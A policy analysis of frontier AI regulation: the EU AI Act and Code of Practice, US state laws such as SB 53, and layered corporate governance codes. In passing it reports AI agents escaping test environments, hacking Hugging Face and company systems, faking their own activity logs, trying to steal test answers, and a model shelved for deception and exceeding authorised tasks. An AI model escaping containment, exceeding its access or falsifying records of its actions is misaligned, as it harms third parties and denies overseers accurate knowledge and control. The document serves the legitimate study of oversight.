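Dalerci and colleagues attribute the pattern mostly to the kinds of company in each group. The signatories in their sample were Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which mostly sell access to their models and need terms of use for commercial reasons. The other group contained more research labs and other organisations that publish their models' weights, which is hard to do without also describing the models' architecture.

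*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers rather than single models, found a larger gap in favour of signatories, 11.2 points out of 100. It too traced most of the gap to what happens after release, such as the information given to users and businesses. It explained the gap cautiously, because the Code had come out midway through the scoring and nobody could yet enforce the penalties. Scores also varied widely within both groups, and xAI, which the index counted as a signatory, was among the low scorers.

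Neither comparison is a good test of the Code. Many of the models that Dalerci and colleagues scored, such as GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2, came out in 2024, before the Code existed. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act. Much of the documentation under the Transparency chapter goes to the AI Office, where outside researchers can't see it. The figures do show that a buyer can learn very little from a signature about how openly a company has documented a given model. They have no bearing on the safety chapter, which covers the more serious risks.

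The public summary of training content would be a better test, because the Act requires it from both signatories and non-signatories and anyone can check for it. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) found in March 2026 that only a handful of providers had published one, and that the major providers had not. Most of those major providers had signed the Code by then, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for failing to comply.

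### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over providers took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model from the EU market. The legal news site Mondaq notes that the Act's maximum fine also applies to a provider that ignores a formal request for information or gives a misleading answer.

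*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and companies go through safety practices together, as the European Commission's first tool of choice. If these are not enough, the Commission can send a formal request for information, then conduct its own evaluation of the model, and then order changes or impose a fine.

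The first formal requests went out in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them, so Mondaq's date of August 29 is too late for at least some. Mondaq described two sets of requests. One went to developers of advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published their training summaries nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the safety requests in a speech in Dublin on October 14 but did not name the recipients.

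The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified two of them as OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions followed escapes from test environments that the two companies had disclosed, including one in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient.

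By November the Commission had sent further questions. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

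Four months is too short to judge the system, but its limits are already visible. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that US export control orders kept the Commission from testing Anthropic's Mythos model for months, and that an official admitted this could happen again. The legal right to examine a model is of little use if the provider's own government forbids the provider to hand it over. Enforcement also carries political risk. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

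A more basic difficulty is that the AI Office mostly learns about a model from the company that made it. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarised, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others noted that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for instance about computing power and test results.

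### Does the Act cover tests that go wrong?

The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on a legal dispute about testing. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. All the incidents happened in tests, including one, described in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Act does not cover these incidents. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, have also warned that the rules do not apply to the testing phase, which they see as a gap that leaves Europeans unprotected.

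The Commission disagrees, though it has explained its position in slightly different ways. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said more cautiously that the Act does not apply during a test, but starts to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the incidents as evidence that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

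The Act gives some support to both sides. The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. Nobody intended these break-ins, so they probably fall outside that definition, even though the agent was loose on the internet. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect there if everything before release were exempt.

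The case is probably stronger if the provider already sells the model in Europe or releases it later, because the Commission can then say that the provider's risk assessment should have covered what happened in development. An experimental model that the provider never releases is much harder to bring under the Act.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code, whose recitals call for risk management throughout a model's life, including before release. This makes it awkward for them to argue that the regulator has no authority over containment during tests. But it does not settle the legal question, because the Commission has always insisted that the Code adds nothing to the Act. The Commission can therefore hardly fine a company for breaking a commitment in an area that the Act exempts. If either company contests a decision, the EU's courts will have to rule on where the exemption ends.

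### Who can update the Code

The AI Office is responsible for amending the Code, and the experts who wrote it have no power to do so. The Office must review the Code at least every two years and may organise formal updates when the technology or the risks change. Counting from publication, the first review is due by July 2027. The Commission has mentioned a possible "streamlined process" for updates but has not described it.

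In a statement issued with the final text, the chairs of the safety chapter recommended a firmer arrangement, with a regular cycle of reviews and, for very rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect immediately. Between reviews, the AI Office would publish guidance on how to apply the Code to new developments. Companies would know from the fixed cycle when their obligations might change, and emergency updates would cover a danger that cannot wait two years. However, companies would then be asked to follow terms they had not seen when they signed, so the chairs were probably right to want emergency updates kept rare.

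They also asked the Commission to apply the systemic risk duties to fewer companies. By some estimates, hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, although the chapter was written for a handful. They proposed raising the threshold, adding measures of capability, and giving providers a quick way to contest their classification. The threshold is still under review.

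The chairs wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall, and they urged the Commission to follow Britain's AI Security Institute in offering higher pay and hiring faster. Before enforcement began, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) then reported an expansion by 38 people, although The New Indian Express later put the total at only about 125. Even if all 38 recruits had joined the safety staff, it would have had 78 people, 22 fewer than the chairs wanted.

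Some of their other proposals have fared better. They asked for a dedicated, anonymous channel for whistleblowers, and the Commission now has a tool that lets employees report illegal conduct in confidence. They also worried that no one at the AI Office was responsible for tracking developments at the frontier, and proposed a foresight unit. On November 16, 2026, the office presented a survey of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum, so it now does at least part of that work.

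## Laws that hold developers to their own published safety rules

The EU Code sets the same ten commitments for every company that signs its safety chapter. Three American states have instead passed laws that require each developer to write its own safety rules and then hold it to them. California's SB 53, the first such law, has been in force since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start a year later.

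The state lists the topics that a large developer's safety framework must cover, and the developer decides what to promise on each. Suppose the state requires developers to describe how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. One company writes that two outside laboratories will test every model for its ability to help make pathogens. Another writes that its own staff will review internal test results. Both descriptions meet the requirement. If each company then releases a model after internal tests alone, only the first has broken the law, because it skipped the outside testing it had promised.

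### Regulation by planning

Legal scholars call this management-based regulation. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer classified regulations by the stage at which the government intervenes. The government can prescribe a method, such as a certain filter on a chimney. It can limit the result, such as the pollution that leaves the chimney, and let the company decide how to stay within the limit. Or it can intervene earlier and require the company to study its own hazards and plan how to control them. American food safety law takes this last approach. A meat plant must identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits for each, and record whether it stayed within them.

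Coglianese and Lazer argued that planning requirements are most useful where the alternatives work badly. Prescribing a method works badly if companies differ so much that no method suits them all, and limiting results works badly if the regulator can't measure those results. Measurement is an extreme problem for frontier AI, since nobody can reliably measure how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe. Differences between companies are a weaker reason to require planning here, because these laws cover only a handful of developers, which train broadly similar models. Common rules should be easier to write for them than for thousands of food plants.

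The approach also works only if companies know more about their risks than the regulator does and have a reason to use that knowledge for the public's benefit. Frontier developers clearly have the knowledge. It is less clear that they have the reason, because a developer bears all the losses from a delayed release but only part of the harm from a disaster. Without outside pressure, it could write an impressive plan and carry on as before. The state therefore needs a way to judge whether a plan is good and whether the company follows it.

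Some evidence suggests that planning requirements can work. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) studied American states that made factories plan how to reduce toxic pollution. Factories there cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, and the effect lasted for up to six years. But those factories also had to report their releases, so anyone could see whether the plans were helping, whereas no comparable figure exists for the risk from an AI model.

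### What California's SB 53 requires

The heavier duties in SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers. According to the statute, which AGORA reproduces, a large developer's framework must describe its approach to:

- using national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them;
- applying safeguards based on the test results;
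- reviewing the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework, including what triggers an update;
- protecting unreleased model weights;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- ensuring, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
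- managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The statute does not set the thresholds or specify how well the safeguards must work. A company could arguably cover the topic of third parties by writing that it rarely uses them.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The company may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information, but it must explain what kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years. About every three months, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't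 use them to check whether a company is following its framework.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, but if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Few events count as critical safety incidents. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that term covers only risks of mass casualties or enormous property damage. An event that causes no actual harm counts only if a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

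The state gets most of its information from the companies, so employees who notice a false statement or a broken rule are an important check. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or managers who can act on it. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

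An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a concern can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The rule is strong but covers only employees whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

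Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under the law. A large developer can be penalized if it fails to provide a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section refers only to large developers.

SB 53 is a much reduced version of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what the legislature dropped, including annual outside audits, a way to shut a model down completely, and safety duties that applied before training began. SB 1047 would also have capped fines at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that used $500 million of computing power, the caps would have been $50 million and $150 million.

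### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter than California's law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

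The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and its fines are a tenth of the original ones. It still gives developers less time to report incidents than California does, only 72 hours. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and can make rules. It has already opened a portal where they must register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new $55 million research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review companies' frameworks and will evaluate AI systems independently.

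These bodies could make New York's law considerably more effective than California's, even though the written duties are similar. SB 53 does not require any agency to judge whether a framework is good. New York will have an office that can do so, and it could in principle use its rulemaking power to require clearer promises. The office's effect will depend largely on what rules it writes and whether it can hire people who understand the models.

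New York's Attorney General will enforce the state's law and announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The New York governor's announcement of the law, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, mentions fines for missing reports and false statements. It does not mention fines for breaking a framework, which California's statute lists explicitly.

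Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that all three laws share one template. Illinois mainly adds an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. Law firms read the rest of the timetable differently. Wilson Sonsini wrote that most provisions start in 2027 and the framework and audit duties later, whereas the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* also puts incident reports and whistleblower protection in 2028.

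| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
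| Main addition to the template | None | Oversight office that can make rules | Annual independent audit |

### Alleged breaches since January 2026

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capabilities as high, a level at which its framework called for safeguards against the model acting on its own. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

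A company that writes its own rule can also offer its own reading of it. Courts can decide what an ambiguous rule means, but only if the Attorney General brings a case.

Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* describes a further accusation that the Midas Project made in September. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI had promised to assess each new model for risks from cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to give the model a risk tier from one to three in each area. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that it complied with the law and had assessed those models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it described as the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. It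 said the newer document explained how its practices matched what regulators required.

The outcome would depend partly on which document is OpenAI's framework under SB 53. If it is the one from May, OpenAI has a problem whether or not it assigned the tiers privately, because a company must both carry out the assessments in its framework and summarise the results in its transparency report. If it is the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has a better defence. But according to the Midas Project, that document has no separate assessment for loss of control, the risk that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated.

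At a hearing on August 10, 2026, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face hack had not met SB 53's reporting threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee holding the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, then asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

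The official's reading makes sense for most of the definition, because nobody died or was injured. It is more debatable for deception. According to an outside investigation cited by Mission Local, the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The statute excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but this was a test of hacking skills, so the state could have argued that the agents' deception of OpenAI was not excluded. It would still have had to show that the deception revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is hard to prove when the model was trying to steal the answers to a test.

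California sued OpenAI over the hack on November 16, but the two laws cited on the cover of the complaint are older and more general than SB 53. One bans unfair competition, including misleading business practices, and the other covers public nuisances. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleged that OpenAI had assured the public that its tests were secure while breaking its own internal policies. The office also said that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents.

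OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state probably chose the older laws for the remedies they offer. SB 53 provides for a fine, whereas here the state is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines it seeks are small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports a figure of $2,500 for each violation, so the state would have to prove 400 violations to reach $1 million against one defendant.

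### How large could a fine be?

A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion that commits one serious breach, such as releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards it had promised, could be fined up to €600 million under the EU's limit of 3% of turnover. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million (about €870,000 at $1.15 to the euro), or roughly 23 minutes of the company's turnover. The EU maximum is about 690 times higher.

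California's limit applies to each violation, but the statute does not explain how to count violations. A company that releases a model without five promised safeguards may have committed one violation or five. Even so, the state would have to prove hundreds of violations to approach the European figure. Even for repeat offenders, New York and Illinois can impose fines of at most $3 million (about €2.6 million).

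These are maximum penalties, and neither California nor the EU has yet shown how much it would impose for a real breach. Bad publicity aside, a company that expects to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from an early release has little financial reason to fear SB 53.

### When a developer loosens its own rules

A developer can also legally change a framework it finds inconvenient. SB 53 requires the company to publish and justify a material change, but the change needs no approval, and the law sets no minimum standard for the new version. The statute also appears to let a company apply a looser rule before announcing it. The company that had promised tests by two outside laboratories could drop the promise, release its model the next day and publish its reasons nearly a month later.

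Developers were changing their frameworks before SB 53 took effect. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It also added a clause that allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Under SB 53, a company that uses a clause like this is still following its framework, so it can lower its safeguards without making a change that the law would require it to justify.

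Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. Its original 2023 policy had committed it to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. *Time* reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* that the company had dropped its commitment to hold back even if its rivals didn't. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the world could end up less safe. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

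Anthropic's argument may be right, and a company should be able to change a promise it no longer believes would help. But the case shows that when a company drops its most demanding commitment, SB 53 can only require it to explain why.

Stelling and colleagues noted in their SaferAI study that outsiders often can't tell a reasonable update from a weakened promise. Companies could make this easier by publishing a log of changes with reasons. They could also state the greatest risk they would accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, so that readers could see whether a new version allowed more risk than the last. Currently, a company can replace one set of safeguards with another and say that the two are equally good.

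Stelling and colleagues published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of their 780 scores, so that others could check their judgements. Their criteria fall into four areas, and the table shows the median score for each area and the score for the best existing practices combined.

| Area | Median | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
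| Risk treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The study's focus on written commitments is especially relevant to SB 53, because a state can only enforce what a company has written down. A developer with a vague framework would have little to fear from the law, whether its safety practices were excellent or poor. The law may even discourage precision, since the Attorney General could later accuse a company of breaking any specific promise it makes.

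### The model that OpenAI shelved

Companies sometimes follow their own rules even when that means shelving a model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

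OpenAI gave up a planned release in a competitive market because of a test result, under standards it could have changed. This is good evidence that companies don't write safety standards only for show. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that month.

It is harder to tell how much SB 53 contributed to OpenAI's decision. The company had just been through the Hugging Face incident and was under investigation by California's Attorney General, so another public failure would have been very damaging for reasons unrelated to the statute. The public also knows about the decision mainly from the company and the press, and can't tell how far below the standard the model fell or whether a slightly better result would have been enough. A company under less scrutiny, or closer to running out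 of money, might have decided differently.

### Proposals for a federal minimum

In an August 2026 blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, proposed to remedy this weakness with minimum federal standards, alongside outside audits. Developers would still write their own frameworks and could promise more than the minimum, but they could not lower their safeguards below it by editing those frameworks. For instance, if the minimum included outside testing of whether models help with pathogens, the company in the earlier example could switch laboratories but could not stop outside testing.

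The effect of a minimum standard depends on how demanding and specific it is. If it only required "appropriate" testing, companies would argue about what "appropriate" means, just as OpenAI argued about the wording of its framework. The scores from Stelling and colleagues suggest that legislators could start with governance. Good practice in that area already exists somewhere in the industry, so they could require every developer to adopt it fairly soon. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined score only 39%, so there is much less to copy, and a regulator would have to develop the standards itself and revise them as testing methods improve.

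OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules in June 2026. Large developers have reasons unrelated to safety to want a national law, since one set of rules is cheaper to follow than three or more. Their support for such a law would therefore matter less than its details, especially how strict it was and whether it replaced the state laws.

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, although members put forward drafts in June. An earlier bill, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would go further than the state laws by requiring developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

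A federal law could also leave developers with fewer duties than they have now, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. For anyone who wants strict rules, a weak national standard that displaced the state laws would be worse than no national standard. SB 53 has a better model for combining state and federal rules, but only for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute if it is at least about as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses the federal rule then has to report only once, but breaking that rule also violates California law.

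## Combining a mandatory core with optional modules

A federal minimum would create two levels of rules for developers, one compulsory and one voluntary. Corporate governance codes have had such levels for decades, and some have three. Their drafters had to decide what to require of every listed company, whatever its size or business, and what only to recommend, and anyone drafting a safety code faces the same decision.

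### Four governance codes with layers

Hong Kong's *Corporate Governance Code*, maintained by the stock exchange operator HKEX, separates its layers most clearly. It begins with mandatory disclosures, which are facts that every listed company must publish, such as how many board meetings each director attended. Omitting one breaches the exchange's Listing Rules. The code provisions come next and work by comply or explain. A company may depart from a provision if it gives considered reasons and explains how it achieved good governance by other means. Departing without explaining also breaches the Listing Rules. The last layer is recommended best practices, which companies may ignore, although the exchange encourages them to report whether they follow them. According to Charltons' *Corporate Governance Code and Related Listing Rule Changes Effective 1 July 2025* (2025), a law firm's guide,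 the current version keeps these layers.

The *German Corporate Governance Code* uses "shall" for recommendations and "should" for suggestions. A company must disclose and explain any departure from a recommendation in a yearly declaration, but it can depart from a suggestion without disclosing it. The code also contains principles, which restate important legal requirements that already bind companies. According to *The Governance System of Germany* (2026), the declarations have had a basis in German company law since 2002, and companies must keep them permanently on their websites. Readers can therefore check whether a company has given the same explanation year after year.

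The Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) explains that the Listing Rules oblige companies to apply the code's principles, but that companies can either comply with its more detailed provisions or explain why they haven't. For example, one principle asks companies to consider how long their directors have served and to refresh the board regularly, and a related provision limits the chair to nine years. A company may keep its chair for twelve years if it explains why, but it may not reject the principle. The compulsory principles are so broad, however, that a company would find them hard to breach.

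South Africa's King V, which applies to financial years from January 2026, also requires boards to assess results. IoDSA's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025* (2025), published by the country's Institute of Directors, sets out an approach called "apply and explain". A company must apply all 13 principles and explain any recommended practice that it has changed or not adopted. The board must then state whether, in its opinion, these steps have produced the code's intended outcomes, which include an ethical culture and prudent control. A company therefore can't claim to be well governed just because it has adopted the practices. IoDSA's *King V Disclosure Framework 2025* (2025) gives companies a standard format for these statements, which should make them easier to compare.

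King V is voluntary, but Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) notes that the stock exchange's listing requirements make some of the code's recommendations compulsory. A voluntary code can therefore gain a mandatory core if another body with legal power makes parts of it binding.

| Code | Compulsory | Comply or explain | Free to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Mandatory disclosures | Code provisions | Recommended best practices |
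| Germany | Principles that restate the law | "Shall" recommendations | "Should" suggestions |
| United Kingdom | Principles | Provisions | Separate guidance |
| South Africa (listed companies) | Principles, and recommendations that the listing requirements adopt | Other recommended practices | None |

### Moving a practice between layers

A layered code can introduce a practice gently and tighten it later. In its *Review of Corporate Governance Code and Related Listing Rules* (2024), HKEX moved several practices between layers at once.

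The exchange had proposed that companies without an independent chair should appoint a lead independent director, whom shareholders could approach with concerns, or explain why they had not. 59% of respondents agreed and 41% objected. The exchange found that companies and investors had different ideas of what such a director was for, and that the role was fairly new in Hong Kong. It made the appointment a recommended practice instead, to give both sides time. Regular reviews of the board's performance were already a recommended practice, and the exchange raised them to a "comply or explain" provision.

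The strictest rules apply to independent directors who have served more than nine years. Previously, a company could keep such a director if the board explained why it still considered the director independent and shareholders then approved the reappointment in a separate vote. At the end of 2023, 810 companies, or 31% of those listed in Hong Kong, still had at least one. The exchange replaced the vote with a ban that takes effect in two stages. From 2028, long-serving directors may not make up a majority of a company's independent directors, and from 2031 a company may not have any long-serving independent directors.

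A safety code could use the same stages. A new method of testing models might start as an optional module, move to comply or explain once several developers had used it, and enter the core when its value was clear. But Hong Kong's pace would be much too slow. Seven years will have passed between the proposal and the full ban on long-serving directors, and the most capable AI models of seven years ago could barely write a coherent page. The drafters would need to set short review periods in advance and have modules that worked move to the next stage by default.

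### Does comply or explain work?

The evidence is fairly consistent. Companies mostly follow the provisions, and many of those that don't explain themselves badly.

Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud examined the annual reports of 245 large non-financial British companies from 1998 to 2004 in *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010). Compliance rose over the period. But companies that departed from a provision often explained why in standard phrases that were of little use to investors, and in about one in six cases they gave no reason.

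A 2009 study for the European Commission, led by the advisory firm RiskMetrics, looked at 270 listed companies in 18 countries. It sorted their explanations for departing from recommendations by how informative they were, from bare statements that the company had departed to reasons specific to its situation. Only 39% of the explanations were informative enough. The study still favoured keeping comply or explain, with better monitoring of companies' explanations.

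Flexibility seems to have some value when companies use it honestly. In *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007), Arcot and Bruno found that British companies that departed from best practice for genuine reasons performed better than the rest, including those that complied with everything. This doesn't prove that departing helped them, because successful companies may find it easier to give good reasons.

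More recent figures come from the FRC, which reviews the reports of about 100 randomly selected companies each year. According to its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), 73 companies disclosed at least one departure in 2022, 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The 2024 figure may not be fully comparable, because the IR Society's *FRC's latest review of corporate governance reporting* (2024) mentions a sample of 130 that year. Part of the fall is probably due to a provision on executive pensions, which used to attract many departures but had only three in 2025.

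The number then rose to 39, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). The most common departures concerned the chair's independence, the chair's length of service and annual reviews of the board's performance. Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026) reports that the FRC considers the new figure broadly in line with a long-term pattern of about a third. The FRC cares more about the quality of the explanations than about the number of departures, so it does not treat the rise as a failure, but it did find the quality inconsistent.

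The true number of departures is probably higher. In *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026), the FRC said that several companies had reported full compliance when they had clearly departed from a provision. In one of the weaker explanations it quoted, a company defended a chair who was not independent by stating that its non-executive directors had determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". The FRC wants a company to describe the background, give a convincing reason for its alternative, address any risks and say when it expects to comply, in language readers can understand.

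Even an explanation that does most of this may leave the underlying problem in place. As an example of a more robust explanation, the FRC's 2025 review cited a company whose board was due for an outside evaluation in 2021. Each year the board had concluded that an outside evaluation would be of limited benefit because so many directors were changing. It had run internal evaluations and would decide in 2025 what to do next. Investors learned what had happened, but the outside evaluation was still several years late. An AI developer could similarly postpone outside testing for one model after another, giving a good reason each time.

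### Who reads the explanations?

Comply or explain relies on the company to publish its reasons and on shareholders to read them and, if unconvinced, to question the directors, vote against them or sell their shares. The FRC leaves investors to decide whether an explanation is satisfactory and expects them to hold directors to account if it is weak.

The mechanism needs investors to weigh the reasons for a departure, but some object to any departure. In guidance for investors and their advisers published in March 2026, the FRC (2026) stressed that a well-reasoned departure is not a governance failure. Other investors ignore departures as long as the company makes money. Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li, in *"Comply or Explain"* (2006), found signs that investors in large British companies tolerated repeated departures more readily when the share price had done well. This is worrying for frontier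 AI, where the developer growing fastest may also be the one taking the largest risks.

A controlling shareholder can also prevent other shareholders from acting on an unconvincing explanation. Supporters of Hong Kong's lead director proposal pointed out that many companies there have a controlling shareholder, whose interests may differ from those of smaller investors. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders could not remove a director even if they all found an explanation unconvincing.

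These problems arise even when shareholders bear the cost of bad governance. When most of the harm would fall on the public, shareholders may read an explanation carefully and still be content with it. Suppose that skipping a test creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion, at a company worth $50 billion. The expected cost to everyone is $100 million. Shareholders can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $50 million. If running the test would delay the release and reduce profit by $80 million, shareholders gain by skipping it, although society as a whole loses.

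Pension funds that own a little of every company have more reason to worry, because a catastrophe would damage their other holdings too. But they have limited influence over a company with a controlling founder.

Other readers can also put pressure on a developer, though none of them can vote out its board. The Midas Project has shown that a small watchdog can compare a developer's conduct with its published framework and get an answer from the company. Business customers can switch to another developer, but they probably care more about a model's reliability than about whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Employees can resign or speak up.

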